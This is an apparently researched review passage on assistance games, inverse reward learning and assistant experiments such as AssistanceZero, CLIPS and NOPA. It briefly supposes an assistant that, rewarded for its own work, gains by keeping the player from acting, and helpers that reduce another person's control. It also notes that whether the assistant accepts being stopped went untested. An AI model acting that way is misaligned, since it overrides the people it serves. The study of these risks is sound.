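No simple formula describes how people's actions follow from what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that giving a complete account would mean answering many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. The practical question is whether a helper with a mostly accurate model of her behaviour will infer a mostly accurate reward function.

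In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error by how differently two reward functions rank all possible policies. A distance of 0 means the rankings are the same, 1 means they are opposite, and 0.5 means they are almost unrelated.

If the helper knows her whole policy, a wrong β is harmless by this measure, because it only rescales the rewards. But when the helper had seen only a single reach for the flour, the probability it gave to pancakes was 65 percent with one β and 40 percent with another.

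A wrong discount rate is much worse. Suppose she can walk straight to work, which is worth 0, or go by way of a café. The helper assumes that she discounts a reward by a factor of 0.90 if it comes one step later. Here are two reward functions it might consider, with invented numbers:

| | First leg, to the café | Second leg, to work | Café route at 0.90 | Café route at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
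| **A** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **B** | 1,810 | −2,000 | 10 | −10 |

At 0.90 the two are indistinguishable, so the helper could choose either. If her true rate is 0.91, choosing B leads to the wrong route. Skalse and Abate prove that something similar happens in any environment where actions matter. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

The café example also shows why this result may be less alarming than it sounds. B involves rewards about 200 times as large as the difference between the routes, and a smaller error in the discount rate would require even larger rewards. A helper with good reason to rule out such rewards would avoid this particular mistake. And if the helper keeps using the wrong rate in the same surroundings, the café route, which she takes, still scores highest under B, and the error shows up when somebody corrects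 the rate.

Mistakes about how the world works can be just as damaging, and it doesn't take extreme rewards to show it. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid. When she steps right, she is equally likely to move straight right or diagonally right in either direction, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose that reward function A gives her +1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. B gives −1 for moving straight right and +2 for either diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Moves straight up or down are worth nothing. On the slippery floor, a step to the right is worth 1 on average under both:

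$$\text{A: } \frac{1+1+1}{3}=1, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{-1+2+2}{3}=1.$$

She therefore behaves the same way whether her reward is A or B, and a helper that knew about the floor would know that it couldn't tell which one she has. But if the helper thinks the floor has a good grip, it sees her step right and concludes that she likes moving straight right. If her reward is really B and the helper pulls her in a straight line, she loses a point with every step, while the helper counts each step as a gain.

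They also prove that even with the right formula, a helper can go badly wrong if its record of her behaviour is slightly off. Someone who cares very little about the choice between tea and coffee picks almost at random, whichever she prefers, so a tiny error in the recorded frequencies can reverse the preference the helper infers. This mistake is harmless when she hardly cares, but the proof extends to cases where she cares a great deal about other things.

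These results all concern the worst case, because a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate point this out and suggest narrowing the set of possible reward functions, as long as it still includes the true one.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) gives a more encouraging result for someone whose behaviour fits the assumed formula for a reward close to her own. She might, for example, be slightly mistaken about her objective or act more randomly than the helper expects. With enough data, the reward the helper learns carries over to new settings about as well as her own behaviour does. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's exact condition for a tolerable error, which similarly requires the error to amount to a small change in her reward. A wrong discount rate or an unnoticed slippery floor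 generally doesn't meet that condition.

The helper may also see no sign that its model of her behaviour is false. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the reward inferred with a false model is still well defined, but it may differ from her actual reward.

### When she isn't teaching

A helper in an assistance game also has to assume either that she is trying to teach it or that she isn't. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse to take a teacher literally or to look for lessons in the actions of someone who isn't teaching.

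In one example, a robot watches a person take one walk and must infer whether it may step on the grass. It knows the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, someone who is just walking is equally likely to use either, but a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and she takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is just walking, lowers its belief that the grass is allowed to one third. A pragmatic robot, which assumes she is teaching, lowers it to zero. If she was just walking, the pragmatic robot has ruled out the grass without good reason. A literal robot watching a teacher makes a milder mistake, because it only learns less than it could have.

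Milli and Dragan prove that this holds in every game where the two share a payoff. Let $U$ be that payoff, with her behaviour first and the robot's second:

$$U(\text{teaching},\text{pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{teaching},\text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal},\text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal},\text{pragmatic}).$$

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a teacher, and the last holds because the literal robot is the best response to someone who isn't teaching. The middle inequality requires only that her teaching does no harm when the robot is literal, so she doesn't have to teach perfectly.

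They then tried both robots on demonstrations by 60 people, which Ho and colleagues had collected for a 2016 paper. Each person crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The rest were told that another person would learn from their demonstration, and they also earned that learner's points. The robots had to guess which colours were safe.

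As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. With people who were trying to teach, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot, though the difference was not significant. This was a surprise, because the pragmatic robot had done better with simulated teachers.

Part of the reason is that people teach in different ways, or not at all. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of the would-be teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so the real people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

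Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help either. A model that mixed teaching and literal behaviour predicted people's moves far better, but it didn't improve the robot's guesses about the colours. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small example, adapted here to the kitchen. In nine meals, the cook makes pancakes three times and omelettes six times, and she starts with the eggs a third of the time for either dish. If the helper's model matches these habits exactly, the helper can't infer the dish from seeing her start with the eggs. A helper that starts with even odds therefore stays at even odds, although an omelette is twice as likely. If its model wrongly has her starting omelettes with eggs two thirds of the time, it reaches the correct two-to-one odds, because the error about her habits cancels the error in its starting odds.

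Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this paper with their argument that a pragmatic robot gives her more control even if its model of her is wrong. Their block-building game makes it possible to compare the two positions. She wants the low shape with probability 1/4 and the tall one otherwise, and the best possible score is 2. If both players are perfectly rational, their payoffs give these averages:

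| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **She builds as if alone** | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| **She teaches** | 1.5 | 2 |

The four numbers follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. But which robot to build also depends on how many people teach. With these numbers, the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than a third of people do.

The averages also don't show that the pragmatic robot does better than the literal one for people whose goal it had considered unlikely, but worse for people with the more common goal who aren't teaching. If she wants the low shape, the literal robot always builds the wrong one and scores 0. The pragmatic robot scores 2 even if she isn't teaching, because her only sensible move happens to be the right signal. If she wants the tall shape and isn't teaching, the literal robot scores 2 and the pragmatic one averages 1, because half the time it mistakes her move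 for a signal.

Milli and Dragan offer both a proof about average payoffs and data from real people, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac rely on proofs and calculations alone. The literal reading looks safer for a robot that learns from a single demonstration by a stranger. The case for the pragmatic reading is stronger when the person can watch the robot and learn how to signal to it.

### When she changes her mind

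Most of these models also assume that her goal doesn't change. A helper that relies on this assumption takes longer to notice a change the more steps it has seen towards the old goal. Suppose the cook takes six steps towards a salad, each four times as likely if she is making a salad as if she is making a smoothie, and then switches to the smoothie. If the helper started with even odds, it needs six equally strong steps towards the smoothie to return to even odds, and a seventh to consider the smoothie more likely. If it instead assumes a 2 percent chance that her goal changes before each step, it gives the smoothie a 68 percent probability after three such steps.

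*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect when a person's goal changes. In one example, a bricklayer's crew moves indoors to install drywall when it starts to rain. The site is too noisy for him to tell the robot, so when he reaches for screws, the robot has to infer that he no longer needs mortar. It shouldn't discard everything it has learned, though, because the buckets of water it has already brought are still useful.

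Their robot has a list of goals and the action sequences that would achieve them. It keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could serve a single goal. When a new action fits none of these subsets, the robot infers that she has changed her mind and looks for a new set of past actions that fits with the latest one. It drops the most specialised actions first. Fetching yogurt, for example, is useful in many recipes, so it is likely to remain relevant to her new goal.

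The robot prefers steps that many of the remaining goals need. Nobody can repeat a step in this task, so once the robot has done the common ones, she is left with those that distinguish one recipe from another. This lets the robot learn what she wants while helping her, without asking any questions.

Ghose and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes. They used all 870 combinations of a first and a second recipe, which averaged 28.7 steps. One type of simulated cook never changed her goal, another changed it once at random, and a third also made a mistake on 10 percent of her steps. When the goal changed, the new method identified the second recipe sooner and made fewer wrong guesses than a Bayesian method that also allows for changes. It also added few extra steps with all three types of cook. When the goal stayed the same, both methods stopped guessing wrongly about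 halfway through.

The researchers also ran the new method on a real robot, with one of them as the cook. She started a berry smoothie, then poured the yogurt into a glass instead of the blender because she now wanted a parfait. The new method soon detected the change and the robot fetched oatmeal, while the Bayesian method didn't detect it until the last step. This was a single demonstration, and she announced each action aloud.

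The method detects a change of goal only when no goal on its list explains enough of what she has done, so a switch between similar recipes may go undetected for a while. The list also has to be complete, and a recipe bank doesn't include goals such as answering the phone when it rings during cooking.

### When she doesn't know what she wants

Some people have no settled goal for the helper to find. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone who is thinking about joining a gym. Joining is worth −1 to her, exercising −16 and the benefits afterwards +30. Going home is worth 0. She discounts *hyperbolically*, dividing a reward that is $t$ steps away by $1+t$, which fits human behaviour better than the constant rate most models use. Before she joins, the whole plan looks worthwhile:

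$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1.$$

Once she has joined, exercising is the next step and the same plan is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so she goes home. Only a constant discount rate rules out such reversals.

A helper that assumes a constant discount rate has to explain why she joined and then left. If it knows that going home is worth 0, it can only conclude that joining was no sacrifice, so it might buy her another membership. A helper that takes her plan as given would drive her to the gym instead, which is what she wanted when she made the plan but not what she wants in the car. Skalse and Abate prove that for people like her, inverse reinforcement learning can't in general recover enough about the reward to identify the best policy. "Best" is itself hard to define, because what she prefers depends on when you ask her.

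*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a person who learns how much she likes each option only by trying it. The helper sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it. A person who chooses better alone doesn't necessarily do better with a helper, because some ways of choosing reveal more about what she has learned.

For instance, suppose she orders the same drink again if she enjoyed it and switches if she didn't. She enjoys tea 80 percent of the time and coffee 60 percent. Without help, she drinks tea on two days out of three and enjoys 73 percent of her drinks. A helper that knows her rule can learn both rates by counting how often she repeats each drink. It can then bring her tea every day, so she enjoys 80 percent of her drinks.

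A helper that assumes she already knows her own taste would misread her. If she starts with coffee, there is a 36 percent chance that she orders it three times in a row. The helper would then count each order as evidence that she prefers coffee, and if it begins to bring coffee unasked, she may never find out that she prefers tea.

### Two kinds of error

A helper that takes her plan as given can't correct her mistakes. If she takes a slow route to work every day, the helper makes that route slightly easier and never suggests another. But its own errors usually do limited harm. The serendipity planner, for example, changes her plan only if that makes it easier for her. If its predictions are right, she ends up no worse off than she would have been alone.

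A goal-inferring helper has no such limit. It can find her a better route, but it can also act against her, and the damage then depends on what it can do. On the closed road, a false estimate alone made it steer her the wrong way.

More evidence doesn't necessarily correct the helper's mistake. Suppose the cook moves the flour every morning to reach the tea behind it, and the helper treats each move as twice as likely if she wants fresh bread. If it starts with even odds, after ten mornings its odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of bread, and they keep rising if it never finds out what she was making. Fern and colleagues' assistant has some protection against this because it finds out afterwards.

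The limit on the fixed-plan helper's errors can also fail. Suppose a fraudster has persuaded a woman to transfer 10,000 dollars. The transfer takes five steps, and at each step there is a 20 percent chance that she realises what is happening and stops. Alone, she completes all five with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33 percent, so her average loss is about 3,300 dollars. If a helper does four of the steps for her, she has only one chance to stop, and her average loss rises to 8,000 dollars. The helper has carried out her plan faithfully but made her much worse off, because doing the steps herself would have given her more time to think.

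Limiting the helper to her plan also fails when it has misidentified that plan. The helper is then acting on a guess about what she wants, as a goal-inferring helper does, but with the added disadvantage that it treats the guess as certain.

### Giving her more control

A different approach is to infer neither her plan nor her reward, and instead give her more influence over what happens, so that she can get whatever she wants. Researchers call this influence *empowerment*. A common definition is

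$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\, I(A;S'\mid s),$$

where $A$ is her action, $S'$ is a later state, and $I$ is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing her action reveals about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose between her actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. A cook who can reach two cupboards has 1 bit. If the helper unlocks two more, she has 2 bits, and the helper doesn't need to know what she is cooking.

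This quantity is hard to compute when there are too many states to list. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train a neural network to estimate it by learning which later states tend to follow which of her actions. The helper's reward is then an estimate of how much her actions influence what comes next. Their method did better than earlier ones on simple test problems and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game too complex for the earlier methods.

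*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to assistants that write code. The assistant learns to fill in the parts of a program that a language model can easily predict, and to stop where the next step is a real choice. In a study, 18 people preferred it to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31 percent more often.

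A helper that maximizes her empowerment doesn't need a theory of her mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem doesn't arise in the same form. But empowerment counts the outcomes she can reach whether or not they are good, so unlocking the cupboard that holds the drain cleaner adds as much as unlocking the one that holds the flour.

Maximizing empowerment also undervalues finishing things. With the ingredients for eight dishes on the counter, the cook can still make any of them, which is 3 bits of empowerment. Once the pancake batter is mixed, she can make only one, which is 0 bits. A helper that maximized only empowerment would avoid mixing the batter, even if she had asked for pancakes. The coding assistant avoids most of this problem by completing whatever is predictable, but a predictable line can still be wrong for an unusual program.

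A helper that gives her more control can leave someone else with less. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) reports simulations in which a helper that increased one person's empowerment substantially reduced another's influence and reward. In a shared kitchen, a helper might keep every burner free for one cook by moving the other cook's pans.

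## What experiments with built assistants show

Most of the assistants described so far choose from a short list of goals written in advance. Fern and colleagues' cooking game, for example, had eight recipes. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for a task with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals and tested it with real people.

### A house that only the player can see

The task is to build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The space has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. The player sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what she does. Both can move, place blocks and break blocks. A correct block action earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so θ is the blueprint. The assistant can give some help while knowing little about the blueprint. Once the player has outlined the foundation,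 for example, it can dig out the inside, but it can't add the final decorations without knowing a lot about what she wants.

The researchers first tried training the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that tries actions and reinforces those that lead to high reward. The assistant practised with a program that imitated human players. That program alone completed 70.8 percent of a house with 200 block actions. With the PPO assistant it completed 71.6 percent with 203, and the assistant's own contribution was zero.

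Laidlaw and colleagues blame the noisy reward, which depends on the player's actions as well as the assistant's. Even a block with a 60 percent chance of being right, worth +0.2 on average, scores −1 four times in ten. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks are wrong, so it mainly learns not to build. The best-tuned version built 7.2 percent of the house, partly because it earned reward only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that rewarding an assistant this way could be dangerous, since it might gain by doing the work itself and keeping the player from acting.

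### Four outputs and a search

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. AlphaZero is given the rules of chess, so it can work out where each move leads. A building assistant isn't told what the player will do next or whether a block belongs in her house, so AssistanceZero predicts both with a neural network that keeps a memory of the session so far.

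| Output | What it estimates | How the search uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which actions the assistant should take | To decide which actions to try first |
| Value | The total reward still to come | To score a situation without simulating further |
| Goal | The probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house | To estimate the reward for an action |
| Player's action | The probability of each thing she might do next | To simulate her response |

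In each simulated step, the search picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that have scored well so far and those that the policy recommends but the search has rarely tried. It draws an action for the player from the fourth output and works out the new state. It then averages the reward over the possible blueprints:

$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R)=\sum_{\theta} R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\;\hat p(\theta\mid h').$$

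Here $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the same history with the new actions added. When the search reaches a situation it hasn't visited, it uses the value output and starts again from the present. After 100 simulations in training, or 20 in live play, the assistant favours the action the search tried most often. Training moves the policy towards the search's choices and the other three outputs towards what happened.

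The sum has more than $10^{400}$ terms, but the assistant doesn't have to list them. The reward for a block depends only on what belongs at that position, so ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions are enough. These 11,000 numbers don't record which blocks go together, as in walls that are all brick or all wood. The network has to learn such patterns from the training houses and apply them whenever it updates its predictions.

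With the same imitation player, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house. Together they completed 79.8 percent, and the player needed 158 actions instead of 200. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the trained policy had already learned what the search would add. In a separate test, a version without memory contributed nothing, as expected if the assistant helps by accumulating evidence about the blueprint.

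### Eight models of the player

An assistant trained this way is a best response to a simulated player, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such players. Two learned without human data to build as efficiently as they could, one through PPO and one through AlphaZero. The PPO model is approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of five people, who built alone in nine sessions and with an experienced human helper in another nine. The last three used piKL, which adds a tree search to each imitation model so that its moves are both humanlike and effective.

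| Simulated player | Prediction error on people building alone | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo sessions | 2.11 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 40% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 42% | 92% |
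| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The prediction error is cross-entropy, which is high when people often take actions to which the model assigned a low probability. The two reward-maximising players predicted people badly and built far too fast. The imitators predicted people well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The piKL players were slightly less accurate than the imitators but built at about a human pace.

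The researchers then trained one assistant with each of the eight simulated players and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero players did worst, and those trained with the piKL players did best. This is practical evidence against using the Boltzmann formula by itself to model the person, at least in this game. For the main experiments, the researchers chose the piKL player trained on all the sessions.

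### Results with simulated and real players

That simulated player needed 245 block actions when working alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, or 27 percent fewer, and the assistant built about 26 percent of the house. With an assistant trained to imitate the recorded human helper, the player still needed 241 actions. That assistant had few recordings to learn from, so this isn't strong evidence against imitation in general.

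Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with the imitation-trained assistant, AssistanceZero and an expert human helper, in an order that varied from person to person. They didn't know which helper they had. On average, they rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

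Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too tall, and after the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. Nobody had programmed a rule for this. Walls in the training houses are usually level, so removing one block probably suggested that its neighbours were wrong too, and the assistant earns a point for each wrong block it breaks. An assistant that treated the player's action only as the next step in a plan would have had no reason to touch the other blocks. The player could undo the assistant's work but could not switch it off, so the study doesn't test whether it would accept being stopped.

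Laidlaw and colleagues present AssistanceZero as a solution to an assistance game, but in practice it uses a fixed-policy model. The piKL player plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it has no reason to place a block to inform the assistant. It may, however, copy signals that the five recorded people gave their human helper.

The participants may have played a little differently when they had help. The imitation model trained on solo play had a prediction error of 2.15 on the assisted sessions, compared with 2.06 for the one trained on assisted play. But the difference is small, and it could arise simply because the blocks a helper places change what is left to do.

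### Instructions that depend on a joint plan

People can usually talk to a helper as well as act in front of it. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* presents a system called CLIPS that learns from both. It assumes that the person has a joint plan π for herself and the helper, carries out her own part, and sometimes mentions a few of the steps. For each possible goal $g$, it combines the probabilities of her actions $a^H_t$ and her words $u_t$:

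$$P(g,\pi\mid \text{actions, words}) \;\propto\; P(g,\pi)\prod_t P(a^H_t\mid s_t,\pi)\,P(u_t\mid s_t,\pi).$$

A language model estimates how likely the person would be to describe the planned steps in the words she used. Like the shared-control software, CLIPS doesn't count the helper's own actions as evidence of her goal.

If a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?", CLIPS can infer that she wants three of each. In a puzzle with locked doors, if she asks for a red key when there are three, CLIPS can infer which one she means from the gem she seems to be heading for. If she asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, CLIPS fetches both.

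The researchers wrote 30 of these puzzles, each with four gems as possible goals, and 25 household problems with 6 to 12 possible tasks. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only her words or only her actions, and with literal helpers that interpreted the instruction without considering her goal. One picked any object that fitted her words, and another picked whichever was easiest to deal with. The scores below are precision, the share of the chosen help that was right, and recall, the share of the right help that the system chose.

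| | Puzzles: precision | Puzzles: recall | Household: precision | Household: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 97% | 97% | 87% | 100% |
| Words only | 90% | 83% | 59% | 96% |
| Actions only | 43% | 40% | 61% | 84% |
| Literal, easiest match | 65% | 54% | 64% | 70% |
| Literal, any match | 58% | 47% | – | – |
| GPT-4V | 39% | 37% | – | – |
| People | 83% | 85% | – | – |

The distinction between the two literal helpers didn't apply to the household problems. Plans were about one and a half times as long with literal helpers as with CLIPS. GPT-4V was an early image-processing model, so its score indicates little about current models. The 100 people in the study judged what the helper should do, but simulated principals carried out the tasks. The problems were also full of the kinds of ambiguity CLIPS was designed to resolve.

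CLIPS treats the person as a more cooperative partner than AssistanceZero does, because it assumes that she plans for both herself and the helper. But its model of her is fixed, and it assumes that she mentions a random selection of the important steps rather than the ones that would be most informative to the helper. CLIPS also doesn't plan questions.

### Help that suits several goals

The household helper in *NOPA* has to infer what someone is doing from her actions alone. A neural network proposes 20 possible goals based on how the room has changed, and a planner predicts her next steps for each. If she does something that isn't in a prediction, the helper drops that guess. It then looks for useful *subgoals*, such as a fork on the table or a plate in her hand, and scores each subgoal $e$:

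$$V(e)=w_r\,p(e)\max(L_M-L_H,0)-w_c\,L_H-w_m\,\Delta D.$$

$p(e)$ is the share of the guesses in which the subgoal appears. $L_M$ and $L_H$ are the numbers of steps she and the helper would need to achieve it. $\Delta D$ is how much further the room would end up from its original state. The $w$'s are weights.

Suppose the helper knows that she needs two plates but not whether she is setting the kitchen table or the coffee table. Fetching the plates would take her 12 steps, and the helper could hand them to her in 4. With the first two weights at 1 and the last term left out, handing them to her scores (12 − 4) − 4 = 4. Putting them on the kitchen table would take her 16 steps and the helper 6, but there is an even chance that it is the wrong table, so this scores 0.5 × (16 − 6) − 6 = −1. The helper therefore hands her the plates.

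The original position of every object also counts as a subgoal. If the helper picks up a fourth fork and then finds that the person needs only three, it can put the extra one back. Removing this ability led to 11.2 percent more unnecessary changes to the room but hardly affected speed. Putting objects back can undo mistakes here because the tasks consist of moving objects, but it wouldn't help if the helper had chopped an onion for the wrong recipe.

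In the simulated apartments, a helper that knew the goal from the start achieved an average speedup of 1.29, which corresponds to finishing in about 44 percent of the time its simulated partner would need alone. NOPA was slower than this helper but faster than all the other methods that weren't told the goal. These included one that committed to the most likely goal, and one based on empowerment that helped with whatever step was most common across randomly chosen goals. Ten people then tried NOPA and two of the other helpers, and the ranking stayed the same. NOPA's speedup with people didn't differ significantly from its speedup with a simulated partner, although a test this small could miss a moderate difference.

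### Do people signal to a helper?

AssistanceZero, CLIPS and NOPA all treat the person's policy as fixed, as REVOIR does its model of how a user answers questions. They therefore don't test the distinctive predictions of the full assistance game: that the person will change what she does in order to inform the helper, that a helper which expects this will serve her better than one that doesn't, and that the two can settle on a way of signalling through practice. Milli and Dragan's test of pragmatic robots used recorded demonstrations, so the people who gave them never saw a robot respond.

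Lazarski and Fernández Fisac generalise the limit on the robot's belief from their block game, and the formula could help researchers design such an experiment. Suppose her goal has $k$ equally good first moves, and a rival goal has $m$, including all of hers. A helper that assumes she acts alone and starts with a belief $b$ in her goal can't raise that belief after one such move above

$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b+k\,(1-b)}.$$

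Suppose a low wall has one good first block and a tower has three, and the helper gives the wall a 20 percent chance. Seeing the person place the wall's first block can raise that chance to at most 43 percent, so the helper will build the tower. An experiment could have people play with both this helper and a pragmatic one, on similar layouts, for long enough to learn how each responds. In the Minecraft study, people built only one house with each assistant.

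Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *Help me help you*, studied signalling between people. In their online game, 80 pairs played ten rounds each without talking. One player had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C, drawn from 48 possibilities. The other could pass or move a block to help.

Two moves can bring the principal equally close to her goal but reveal different amounts about it. In one layout, moving one blue block is consistent with six possible goals, while moving a green block off another blue block is consistent with twelve. When principals began with a useful move, they tended to choose one that ruled out more goals than a randomly chosen useful move would (p = 0.002). Nobody had asked them to teach, so this supports the first prediction, at least when the helper is human.

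The helpers passed on more than 40 percent of their first turns and less often later, but this doesn't show whether they interpreted the principal's moves as signals. Kumar and Steyvers compared two models in which the helper assumes that the principal is simply making useful moves. The better-fitting model was more likely to pass when the two most likely goals were close in probability. But a helper who understood the signal might also wait, since even the more informative move in the example leaves six goals possible. The helpers may also have been unsure which goals were possible. Testing a third model, in which the helper expects the principal to signal, would address the question more directly.

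### Plans, next actions and goals on the same task

The household study by Patel and Chernova also compares robots that predict a person's next actions with one that infers her goals. The goal-inferring robot, GAP, uses a language model to group past activity by goal, such as making a cereal breakfast. It learns the resident's usual steps for each goal, then estimates which goal she is pursuing and which will come next. They tested the robots with the simulated resident who could undo or redirect the robot's moves, and with another who follows a fixed script, skipping only the steps the robot has already done.

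| Robot | Actions saved, scripted resident | Actions saved, responsive resident |
|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO, predicts her next actions | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| STREAK, predicts her next actions | 20.3% | −159.9% |
| Prompted language model, predicts her next actions | 19.5% | −174.5% |
| GAP, infers her goals | 30.8% | 17.7% |
| Oracle, knows her future moves | 51.3% | 44.4% |

GAP has an advantage whether or not the resident responds, but the advantage is much larger when she does. A robot that predicts single actions can make worse predictions after its own mistakes change the room. GAP can keep following the goal, because its record of the usual steps doesn't depend on who carries them out. But GAP also learns how early to act and which placements she accepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of inferring goals. With the responsive resident, about a quarter of GAP's actions prepared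 for goals she hadn't started. These actions were 53 percent accurate, compared with 62 percent for help with her current goal.

All of these robots work silently. *PACT* (2026) tested a robot that decides whether to ask before it acts. In simulated tasks spread over several days, this robot gave more accurate help than robots that only inferred what the person wanted.

The Minecraft study also included a helper that predicts next actions, like the tools that autocomplete code. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated building sessions with the blueprint removed, and it acted mainly when it was confident about the player's next move. It built 2.3 percent of the house and reduced the simulated player's actions from 245 to 240. The researchers never tested it with people. This baseline can represent a helper that continues what the player seems to be doing without planning towards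 her goal, but not one that knows her plan, because nobody told it which blocks came next. It also learned only from those sessions, whereas AssistanceZero practised with a player and received rewards, so goal inference may not explain the whole difference.

The oracle in the household study comes closer to a helper with her plan, but its information about her future moves was always correct.

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, analysed data from 196 people who worked through sets of five or six tasks on a screen with a virtual robot. Some tasks needed both of them at once. One robot divided up the work at the start and kept to that plan unless it became unworkable. A second made a new plan each time the person reached a task, which saved an average of 0.52 seconds per set. A third inferred from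 the person's movements which task they were heading for and replanned before they got there. This saved another 0.47 seconds, even though the inference was wrong about 27 percent of the time. When the third robot was told the person's next task, it saved 0.69 seconds over the second robot. People also preferred the robots that adapted more.

The inflexible robot followed its own plan for itself and the person, who had never seen that plan, so its poor result isn't evidence against a robot that follows a plan the person chose. Liu and colleagues also don't expect adaptation to help everywhere. They give the example of manufacturing, where someone schedules the work in advance and people have preferred robots that take the lead and give them instructions.
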